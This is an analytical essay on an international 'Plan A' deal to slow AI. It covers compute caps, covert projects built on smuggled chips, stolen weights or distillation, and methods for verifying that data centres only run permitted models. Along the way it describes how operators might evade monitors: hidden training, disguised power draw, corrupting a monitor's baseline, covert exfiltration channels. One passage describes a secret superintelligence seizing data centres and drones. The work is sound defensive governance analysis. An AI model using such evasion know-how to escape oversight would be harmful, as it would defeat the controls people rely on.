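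Davidson hopes to limit the leaks with better security and with algorithms that help only large projects. The history of Chinchilla scaling suggests that such algorithms exist. AI developers did not correct their rule for dividing compute between model size and data until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake had mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it took many massive runs. A small secret project would have had little chance of finding this improvement and little use for it. But other improvements help projects of every size and reduce the hardware needed to train a dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten warns that a deal becomes unenforceable once somebody can train one on a university laboratory's hardware.

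Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by limiting computing power and letting algorithms improve, because that is easier to reverse. Governments could later allow more chips, although building them would take a while. If they had let computing power grow instead and that proved to be a mistake, they would have to destroy extremely expensive data centres and factories, and the owners would resist.

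Governments cannot withdraw an algorithm either, which this argument leaves out. If they spent five years improving software and then discovered a large secret project, that project would already have benefited from those five years. Both approaches therefore involve something irreversible, and the choice depends on whether the deal is more likely to collapse or to miss a secret project big enough to matter. Scott Alexander, in his defence of Plan A for Astral Codex Ten, ranks collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly and hidden compute as the second. If that ranking is right, it somewhat supports Davidson's approach.

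*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. In his list, Larsen invites somebody to write a version of Plan A that limits mainly compute, which he grants would be "more enforceable". Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, whereas deciding which research is dangerous takes constant judgement. A reader who replied to Davidson on Forethought's site asks how the American and Chinese governments would ever agree on which research is good.

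### What a capped version would have to settle

A version of Plan A that caps compute would need a specific limit. Freezing compute probably wouldn't be enough, because in the team's model a freeze at the start of 2029 would delay superintelligence only until about 2035, five years before Plan A's date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds that if compute grew more slowly, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive about four years later, with longer delays for longer tasks. To delay superintelligence until 2040, governments would have to reduce the compute available for research or restrict software too.

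The cap would also restrict AI less each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient annually. At that rate, in less than four years, a fixed stock of chips could do work that would take 100 times as many chips today. This progress would probably be slower under a cap, but it wouldn't stop. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or decide which algorithms companies may use, so the capped version would still require the judgements about research that make Plan A hard to enforce.

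Plan A already includes a cap-and-trade scheme for new compute, which could be a starting point. Its limits would have to be set in terms of computing power, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last. The rules would also need to specify whether existing factories may replace worn-out AI chips, and how many chips they may make for phones, cars and other products.

Dividing a fixed stock of chips between the United States and China would be harder than dividing a growing one. In Plan A, China can catch up without the United States giving up any chips, because most of the chips in 2040 are new. Under a freeze, China would have to accept a tenfold disadvantage, or the United States would have to give up more than half its chips to reach the shares in Plan A. Davidson would like a plan that preserves more of America's lead, since he fears that Plan A would leave China well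 placed to win a renewed race and create a global dictatorship. China's leaders, who join Plan A partly to secure a tie, would have much less reason to sign his version.

Total research transparency would also need rethinking. Publishing everything makes sense when most progress comes from larger training runs that a secret project cannot copy. If most progress came from software, each publication would give away much of the latest advance. A capped version might let inspectors from both countries see all research while the public saw only part of it, but this would reduce the outside scrutiny that Plan A relies on to expose dangerous work.

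A cap would also shrink the rewards that are supposed to keep both countries in the deal. Astral Codex Ten describes two: tens of billions of researcher-years of AI work on alignment, and a citizen's dividend pegged to compute that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Neither is possible on anything like that scale with the chips of 2030. The plan would have to give both countries another reason to stay, and show that a much smaller AI workforce could still solve alignment before the deal collapsed.

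Finally, somebody would have to decide when to lift the cap. Davidson expects governments to learn over time whether they can carry out MACD quickly and reliably, whether they can eliminate secret projects, and whether developers can write software that is useless to anyone with only a few chips. A plan with a cap would have to specify in advance which findings would justify building more data centres and who would judge those findings.

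## Secret AI projects: hidden chips, stolen models and distillation

Plan A assumes that somebody may cheat on a deal to slow AI. Such a deal gives each government a reason to carry on in secret, since a small lead is worth more once everybody else has slowed down. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that governments frightened enough of AI to sign the deal would be too frightened to break it. Another replies that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit for AI, and each would still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it. Governments do sometimes keep promises they would profit from breaking, but a deal between rivals can't depend on that.

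### What a covert project needs

AI chips are the hardest thing for a secret project to get, because only a few factories make them and inspectors would watch where the new ones go. Electricity is easier to get, but heavy use of it is hard to hide. One H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would draw up to 350 megawatts, not counting cooling, although newer chips need less power for the same work. In the scenario's worst case, China builds its secret data centre under a hydroelectric dam.

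A secret AI project also needs researchers and engineers who will keep quiet for years. Any of them could defect, and foreign spies may notice when well-known scientists stop publishing. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone manages to build them, would make staff an even bigger risk.

A covert project could get algorithms with almost no effort, because total research transparency makes them public. It also needs a model to start from. A government can copy whatever models its own companies have before the deal begins, but later models would be much more useful, because the legal projects will train them with far more compute than anybody could hide. The covert project could obtain these later models' capabilities by stealing their weights or by distilling them.

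### How large a project, and how fast

The AI Futures Project models all this in a supplement to the scenario, *Covert AI Projects*. It assumes that China begins competently diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States competently enforces the plan's policies. A reader of Larsen's post quotes the result that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Larsen replies that this is before the team accounts for detection.

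These numbers are consistent with each other. The team puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5 million is 0.75 per cent of that. Scott Alexander's defence of Plan A uses 1.5 per cent, which is just above the top of the interval and so closer to a bad case than to an expected one.

The branch of the scenario in which China cheats uses a smaller figure, about 500,000. One reader calculated that China's secret project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. In the branch where everybody races, superintelligence arrives in 2031, only about a year after Plan A's controls take full effect. The reader was baffled that a government able to read all the published research would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

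The team answers that a hidden project would have too few chips. About half of the 200 million chips do AI research, so the hidden project has 200 times less research compute than the rest of the world combined. A single leading company is a fairer comparison, and the team says elsewhere that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. Under Larsen's best guess, that slows an intelligence explosion about 14-fold, so one that would have taken a year would take 14, ending in 2044 if it started in 2030.

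The same arithmetic is much less comforting for a larger project. If 500,000 chips are a thirtieth of what a leading company had, the company had about 15 million. That gives these results for projects of other sizes.

| Hidden compute, in H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 200 million | Compared with a leading company | Time to complete a one-year explosion (Larsen's range) |
|---|---|---|---|
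| 500,000 (the scenario's cheating branch) | 0.25% | 30 times less | 14 years (6 to 22) |
| 1.5 million (median before detection) | 0.75% | 10 times less | 6 years (3.5 to 8) |
| 3 million (Alexander's share) | 1.5% | 5 times less | 3.5 years (2.4 to 4.3) |

This extends a rough rule a long way, and the team's full model may give different answers. Still, Astral Codex Ten says a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would take "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. By this rule, it would finish one in under four years, unless secrecy made it very inefficient. A decade or more seems to fit a project one-sixth as large.

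A larger secret project could also finish before its chips wear out. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would wear out its hardware more than twice and have to replace it while inspectors were watching, but a project that needed less than four years would avoid this problem. However, a larger project is easier to find. The team gives a project with 30 times less compute than the old leaders only about a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being caught. The same estimate for a project with three or six times as many chips would be useful.

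The table also leaves out what the project would learn from other people's research. With a thirtieth of the chips the leading companies had just before the deal, the project could do what they could do then once software became 30 times more efficient. That would take less than three years if published algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, a recent estimate of the current rate. If the Consortium held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about eight years, or about 19 at 1.2-fold.

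So Plan A depends on how much regulators can slow algorithmic progress. One commenter doubts they could slow it more than twofold, since companies and countries would get around the rules and overworked agencies would let them. At half the current pace, algorithmic progress would make up for the thirtyfold shortage in about five and a half years. Another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, conceded in a podcast that regulation has to account for most of the slowdown, because a publication requirement won't discourage enough research by itself.

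In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, researchers come close to continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits worldwide notice quickly, and people argue openly about whether to go ahead. The technique would be very valuable commercially, but it would undermine safety tests that study a model before release, and it would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. However, a covert project can already read about the breakthrough by the time people are debating it, so a ban would restrain only those who obey it.

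The authors and some of their readers disagree about what a cheat could do with a better AI. The authors think a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, where everybody else has powerful AI too. Under a full halt it might gain a lot, since after ten years of quiet progress it could be close to automating AI research while nobody else was even trying. A critic who would rather dismantle the chip industry thinks a secret project would be more dangerous under Plan A. In a world without many chips or robots, a secret superintelligence would have to build an industrial base where satellites could see it, but under Plan A it could try to take over the data centres, robots and drones that already exist. Both arguments seem sound, but the first is about how much a secret project would gain from its research, and the second is about how dangerous the finished AI would be.

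### What smugglers have managed so far

The illegal trade in AI chips is the best available check on the team's range. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that the United States has required export licences for the most powerful chips since 2022 and has refused them by default for exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

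Epoch AI estimates this figure in two ways. The first is to count chips leaving the legal supply chain. Its researchers collected indictments and press investigations that together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undiscovered smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second is to count chips arriving on the Chinese market, where selling them is legal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000.

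The two results overlap, which is encouraging, but both are based on little evidence. Two alleged cases make up nine-tenths of the diverted compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

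The allowance for undiscovered smuggling matters even more. Epoch AI guesses, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling appears in the public record, and accepts that the true share might be as low as 10 per cent. The final interval is also probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, which makes the result look more certain than either estimate alone. This is justified if their errors are unrelated, but both estimates depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

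Earlier work gives similar numbers for individual years. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips, but the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS. Epoch AI thinks the total computing power of smuggled chips tripled between 2024 and 2025, as sellers moved to newer chips and tighter American rules raised demand.

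The 3 per cent figure is twice the top of the team's range, but the two percentages measure different things. Chips smuggled into ordinary Chinese data centres have evaded American export controls, and to stay hidden under Plan A they would also have to evade inspectors who can enter the buildings. The same smuggled chips would also become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows. Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the team expects 200 million by 2029. The smuggled chips would then be 0.3 per cent of the total, and many would be near the end of their lives.

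That share is still slightly larger than the covert project in the scenario. Profit-seeking smugglers, whom the Chinese government may not have organised, have probably already moved about as much compute as China hides in the branch where it cheats. A state that planned the operation could presumably smuggle more. It could also take chips from its own factories, which requires no smuggling and would not appear in Epoch AI's data.

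The team modelled a secret Chinese project, but an American one would be easier to supply with chips. Forethought's critique of Plan A puts the United States' share of the world's compute before the deal at 80 per cent and China's at 8 per cent. On those figures, hiding 1.5 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would mean concealing about 9 per cent of China's compute, but less than 1 per cent of the United States'.

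### Steps that would shrink the hidden stock

In the AI Futures Project's list, Larsen asks for near-term steps against covert projects but doesn't propose any. The evidence on smuggling suggests starting with sales records, because inspectors can't search for a chip they don't know exists.

According to Astral Codex Ten, inspectors at the start of a deal would easily find the largest data centres, which are the size of small cities. They would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips. These records can identify the first buyer, but they are less useful for tracing a chip that has been resold several times, especially if one of the resellers no longer exists.

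A registry would fix this by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location, and updating the record at every resale. It can't do much about chips that have already disappeared, but most of the chips that will be in use when the deal starts don't exist yet. If the world's stock grows at a constant rate from 22 million at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the start of 2029, it will be about 46 million at the end of 2026. A registry that began then would cover more than three-quarters of the chips in use when the deal started. Each year of delay would roughly double the number of unregistered chips.

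Someone also has to check the registry against real buildings. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites shows what such a check can find. Since a couple of huge alleged schemes account for most of the known diversion, auditing a few dozen large buyers would probably achieve more than chasing students carrying a few chips in their luggage. But the auditors would need to look for diversion. In one case in Epoch AI's database, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough that Nvidia's staff visited, but they came to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

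Location checks would make the registry harder to falsify. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Nobody has to visit the site, and the owner reveals only a general area. The key has to stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, so a government would have to treat a long gap in responses as a reason to visit.

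Both measures track chips. This is probably better than looking for secret data centres, because developers are increasingly able to spread one training run across many sites, none of which needs to look unusual from above.

Ordinary enforcement is the least novel step and could start immediately. American officials could investigate more front companies and impose penalties large enough to outweigh the profits. Several bills would help, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, and the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with Chinese customers who rent restricted chips abroad instead of importing them. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its estimate because renting them is generally legal. They are less useful to a covert project than chips it physically holds, since the cloud company could cut off access when the deal began.

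None of these measures cover chips made in China, because American law doesn't apply to them. The more successful export controls are, the larger the share of China's compute that comes from its own factories, where only the Chinese government keeps the records. Before a deal, foreign governments could estimate production from the manufacturing equipment and materials that China buys. Once a deal began, inspectors could compare a factory's records with its consumption of silicon wafers and electricity, but a year's output might already be missing. Work on Larsen's question could start with how accurately outsiders can estimate China's chip output, since the error is roughly the amount that China could hide.

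In the discussion below his post, Larsen says the timing of the deal also matters. He worries much more about covert projects if the deal begins after AI has automated coding, since a cheater would then start with most of what it needs. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that point. He thinks things look very good with that timing and would look better still with an earlier start.

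### Agreeing that nobody can steal the weights

Limiting a covert project to a small stock of chips only helps if the project also has to train its own models. Training a frontier model may take months in an enormous data centre, but a much smaller data centre can run a stolen copy. A single theft could therefore give a covert project any model that the legal projects train with their growing advantage in compute.

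Under Plan A, the most likely thief of a company's model weights is the company's own government. Plan A expects dozens of companies in many countries to reach the frontier, so a government that wanted a covert project could take the weights from a company on its own territory. It could send an official with a court order, or use people it might already have on the staff. Companies usually worry about foreign spies, and few security teams have ever had to protect a model from their own government. Foreign inspectors would have to be part of the defence, but any of them could also be a spy.

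Governments would struggle to agree that the defence works, because a thief would copy the model and leave the original in place. Ten years without a known theft could mean that the security is excellent or that thefts went undetected. Mock attacks would help, but a government that found a way in would gain more by saving it for later than by reporting it, so the teams each side assigned to these tests might perform worse than its real attackers. Independent teams offered large cash rewards would have more incentive to report weaknesses, but probably fewer resources than a state.

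Physical limits are a more reliable basis, because engineers from both countries can check them with the same arithmetic. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, for a total of one terabyte. Guards would have to hold all outgoing traffic to about 13 kilobits a second, or roughly 260 words of plain text a second, for the model to take 20 years to copy over the network. A site that only does research could work within this limit, but a data centre that serves millions of customers couldn't. It would need some other protection, such as equipment that lets only ordinary text through and looks for anything hidden in it. The limit rises in proportion to the size of the model.

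Building such sites takes time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the American consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that developers can't add security at the end, because critical infrastructure takes years to deliver and nobody can redesign a chip quickly. Gladstone AI is unlikely to endorse Plan A, since it wants a national project that also disrupts its rivals, but its point about lead times applies to Plan A too. The scenario allows a year at most, which seems very fast unless construction of the secure sites begins before the deal.

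Larsen says the date can slip, but waiting has risks. If chip factories keep running at the rate the scenario expects in the early 2030s, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year, and so does the overhang that would be released if the deal collapsed. A long dispute over security would leave the world with far more computing power and no progress on the AI systems that are supposed to solve alignment. The governments could avoid this by pausing chip production too, but in the scenario they don't.

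They could also require stronger evidence of security as the potential damage from a theft grows. In early 2030 the best legal models would be only slightly better than those a cheat had copied before the deal, so a theft would give away little. By 2034, after a 200-fold increase in compute, it could give away most of what the slowdown was meant to protect. The Consortium could therefore allow modest training runs under imperfect security and require much stronger evidence before each large increase. Negotiators may find it easier to settle several smaller arguments about how much damage a theft would do than one about whether theft is possible. If they could not settle one of these, training would stop at whatever level the more suspicious side could tolerate.

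### What distillation gives away

Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, anyone who collected enough of its answers could train another model to imitate them. This avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, which is the part of training that takes the most experiments.

In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported how well distillation had worked with its R1 model. It trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had generated. A popular chatbot gives that many answers in well under an hour. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent. Distillation therefore closed almost four-fifths of the gap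 between that model and R1.

The Consortium can't tell from this how much a covert project would gain from distillation. Competition problems have short answers that a computer can check, and the smaller model had already learned a lot of mathematics before it was trained on R1's work. Distillation may do much less for skills that the smaller model lacks entirely, or for the judgement that AI research requires. Relying on that limit would be risky, because a covert project would most want to copy those skills.

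In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) describes "distillation attacks" as part of a coordinated Chinese campaign that also includes direct theft and sabotage, and wants the American government to go on the offensive.

Developers everywhere use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. It is hard to tell from outside how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because Chinese companies also do their own research and buy smuggled chips. American developers have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, competes with the Chinese developers and argues that America's lead in compute comes from innovation and export controls, and that the country should avoid squandering it.

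Plan A would remove most of the grounds for this complaint. Under the plan, research is public and dozens of companies are meant to catch up, so a Chinese company that openly distils an American model would be acting roughly in line with it. The Consortium would have to prevent only the distillation that feeds a covert project, but the two kinds look the same from the outside because both consist of customers asking a model many questions.

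Larsen says that his team has some mitigations and wants better ways to limit the gain. Companies could verify who their customers are, restrict how much each can ask, and watch for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. They could also hide a model's written reasoning, since an imitator can learn more from it than from the final answer. The team already expects monitoring to make it very hard for a covert project to get legal AIs to do its research. Distillation is harder to catch because the individual questions can be harmless, and DeepSeek's result suggests that a limit on volume would have to be very strict to make much difference. Plan A also calls for AI to spread widely, and every new customer adds traffic in which a covert project could hide its questions.

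Plan A's ceiling on AI capabilities doesn't solve the problem either. A distilled model is usually somewhat worse than the model it copies, so from 2035 a covert project could expect distillation to take it only to roughly the level of top human experts. But AIs at that level can automate the project's research, and the project has no reason to stop at the ceiling.

The Consortium could directly measure how much distillation would help a covert project. Before releasing a model, it could give an authorized team the resources such a project might have, say 500,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or a scaled-down version of them. The team would ask the new model as many questions as an undetected customer could, train the best imitator it could, and test it on AI research instead of school mathematics. It would also train a second model on the same chips without the new model's answers, and comparing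 the two would show how much time distillation saves. The result would be a lower limit, since a real covert project might have better methods, and the team would have to repeat the test as models improved. Researchers could run a small version today with open models, using a tiny fraction of the compute, and see whether the gain grows or shrinks as the gap between the imitator and the model it copies widens.

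## Checking that data centres only run existing models

In his list for the AI Futures Project, Larsen's first request on verification is for the capacity to convert existing data centres so that their owners can use them only for inference. Plan A would need this capacity within months of the deal to enforce its first-year ban on new training.

The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model, and inspectors would need special tools to tell which they are doing. Without such tools, a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by a blogger who signs as David (in Somerville), says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let governments turn them back on, so how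 much would be lost in a pause depends largely on the tools.

### Why inference comes before training

Plan A proposes to verify inference first and training later, as Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. An inference-only rule needs little judgement, because governments agree on a list of permitted models and inspectors only have to check whether each reply came from one of them. To check training, inspectors would have to decide whether each run stayed within limits on its size, data or purpose.

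Inference also comes in small, separate pieces. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the settings can reproduce a chatbot's reply without knowing what the data centre was doing an hour earlier. Training, by contrast, is one long calculation in which every step starts from the result of the last. To repeat a single step for a model with a trillion parameters, inspectors would first have to load the weights and the training program's working data, which could come to ten terabytes or more, whereas even a very long prompt takes up only a few megabytes.

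Training a large model also requires more communication between chips than running one. A small group of chips can answer a question by itself, but a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to the model. Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks. If inspectors also limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. Methods for training with less communication already exist, but there is no good public data on how well they would work at the frontier.

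*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or recomputing enough of their output, would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Developing algorithms to get around these measures would take at least a year, if it is possible at all, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. That exception matters because Plan A's deal begins only about a year before AI would otherwise automate coding.

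### From declaration to recomputation

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026), Naci Cankaya describes how a retrofit might work between two governments that don't trust each other's hardware. The design is a working draft, which Cankaya published so that engineers would find its mistakes. Suppose American inspectors want to check a data centre in China. (Chinese inspectors would do the same in the United States.)

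The operator first divides the chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred, each with a small number of links to the outside. It declares which models the chips run, and later lists what each stretch of network traffic contained. The inspectors don't have to believe these claims, but can use them to decide what to test.

Workers then fit an optical splitter, a piece of glass that copies the light passing through the fibre, to each link. The splitter contains no electronics, so either side can confirm in a laboratory that it does nothing else. The copy goes to a network tap, which records traffic without interrupting it.

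The tap computes and signs a hash of each block of traffic. A hash is a short string of digits that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can practically turn back into the data. Changing one character of the original produces a completely different hash. The Americans receive only the hashes, and the Chinese operator keeps the traffic. If the operator later altered its records, they would no longer match the hashes.

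China would suspect that the tap was sending out more than hashes, so another splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits. The operator recalculates the hashes to check them. Chinese equipment also converts the outgoing light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. The Americans get a copy of the result to check that nobody changed it. This setup is elaborate, but it avoids the need for a complex chip that both governments trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

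Some time after the work is done, the inspectors choose a few hashes at random. The operator doesn't know in advance which ones they will choose, so it can't be honest only about the work that will be checked. The operator takes the matching data to a set of isolated computers inside the data centre. These computers might fill as few as three server racks.

In the room, ordinary AI chips run the declared model on the recorded prompt. Nobody gives these chips the reply the operator reported, so a compromised chip can't copy it. Each government uses its own small, simple computer to compare the new reply with the reported one, and only a very short verdict leaves the room.

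The rerun has to match exactly. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can slightly change the result and occasionally produce a different word. Cankaya proposes that the operator log the details that affect this order, such as how many requests a chip processed together. An engineer who commented on the draft objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would ruin the comparison. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and the engineer conceded the point for inference but not for training. DeepSeek reports that making its software predictable slowed it very little, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports a slowdown of about 5 per cent.

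### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of the records is false, and inspectors check n of them at random. The chance that they find at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one record in a thousand is false, a single check has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the operator.

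| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a huge data centre takes no more samples than checking a modest one. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 daily checks would cover about one request in 5.7 million. At that rate, an operator who falsified only 0.01 per cent of its records would have a 26 per cent chance of being caught on the first day and a 95 per cent chance of being caught within ten days.

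If all records cover about the same amount of computing, an operator who falsified 0.1 per cent of them would gain the use of about 200 of its 200,000 chips, which is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But if one record could cover a very long computation, a tiny share of false records could hide a large share of the computing. The rules would have to limit how much work one record may cover, or inspectors would have to choose larger records to check more often.

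Sampling works well here because a government that cheats also wants to stay in the deal, so it has to escape detection every time. Sampling works less well if honest records sometimes fail the check. If faulty chips and software bugs caused one honest record in 10,000 to fail, 3,000 checks a day would produce about two false alarms a week from this one group of chips, and a cheating government could claim that a real violation was another fault.

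A commenter on Cankaya's draft fears that an operator could let inspectors get so used to these false alarms that they ignore anomalies. The risk is greatest when software has to judge what a computation was for. The result of comparing a reply with a listed model's output is harder to dispute, which is another reason to begin with inference. Cankaya wants both governments to test the system together before relying on it, learn what its ordinary faults look like, and agree on how much more each must disclose after a mismatch. The draft leaves open what an investigation would involve, which may be harder to settle than the engineering.

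### Work that appears in no record

If a chip is secretly used to train a model and sends nothing outside its group of chips, it creates no false record, so inspectors can't detect the training by sampling records. They also have to account for what the chips could have done with the time and memory not used for the recorded work.

They can start by estimating how much computing the declared work required and comparing it with the hardware's capacity. A large gap would be suspicious, but gaps also occur when an operator has declared everything. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and typically use less than half of their capacity for arithmetic. An operator might be able to use some of the spare capacity for undeclared work.

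Memory is easier to test. Inspectors can fill the spare memory with random numbers, then ask for some of them back at unpredictable moments. A machine can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, but fetching the numbers from another machine takes 1 or 2 microseconds. A slow answer would suggest that the operator had moved the numbers elsewhere to free up space.

The same method can erase a partly trained model, but it is slow. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping the group's solid-state drives would take hours. In an early test by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification, wiping a whole rack took about a day. Keeping the drives outside the racks would save most of that time, but wiping would still take far too long to repeat every few minutes.

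A secretly trained model is also of little use until someone gets it out of the data centre. The taps monitor the network, and guards can stop people from carrying drives out, but an operator might try to send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers these the most important hidden channels to close, and recommends radio jamming and power-line filters. These measures don't help with undeclared data centres.

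### Proofs and sensors

Recomputation brings customers' prompts and the model's weights into a room with equipment controlled by a rival government. Total research transparency covers the algorithms, but not the weights or customers' conversations. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem by using cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, without revealing the secret data.

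The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This works rather like a hash and prevents the operator from switching models later. When inspectors pick a reply, the operator generates a proof that the committed model produced it. The inspectors can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The difficulty has been the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best existing systems as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype, and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI.

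Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Across the tests, making a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and at the heaviest load it took 94 times as much. (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.) Preparing each model also takes the operator 39 minutes, and this preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

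Inspectors need proofs for only a sample of replies. Proving every reply would be impractical, given the overhead of 70 to 95 times. One H100 running FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, so it can prove a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds and could make the 3,000 daily proofs in Cankaya's example in under eight hours. Frontier models are larger and many requests are longer, but even if each proof took 100 times as long, the operator would need only about 32 of its 200,000 chips.

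Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle, and trust in the code may be a bigger one. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and that its proofs don't reveal secrets. The Lean work doesn't show that the paper, the formal protocol and the running program match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. A rival government would want its own experts to do this. FlashProve also doesn't prove what else a chip did, so it could replace the recomputation room but not the taps or the memory tests.

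*TOPLOC* describes a method in which the operator saves small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it generates text. Someone else can use them to check whether the operator changed the model or the prompt, with a fraction of the computation needed to generate the text. This could let a verifier check more text with the same computing power.

Another approach uses physical sensors, which don't read the data at all. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current during idling, inference and training, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current inside it. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities alone, so that it would flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training,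 including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In another test, training alternated with permitted inference, and the model detected all 188 episodes of training with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to measure a rate reliably, but if every chip in Cankaya's example behaved this way, inspectors would face about 545,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine many readings, or use an alarm only to decide which records to recompute. An operator could use disguises other than these five, because it has considerable control over how much power a program draws from moment to moment.

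A more basic problem is the reference recording of permitted work. If it leaves something out, false alarms make the mistake obvious. Without any examples of idling, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. But if an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. Inspectors could reduce this risk by recomputing everything a few chips do during the recording, which would be practical on such a small scale.

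| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A permitted model produced the sampled reply | Similar computing to the original reply, plus storage and a secure room | The other side's equipment handles secret data |
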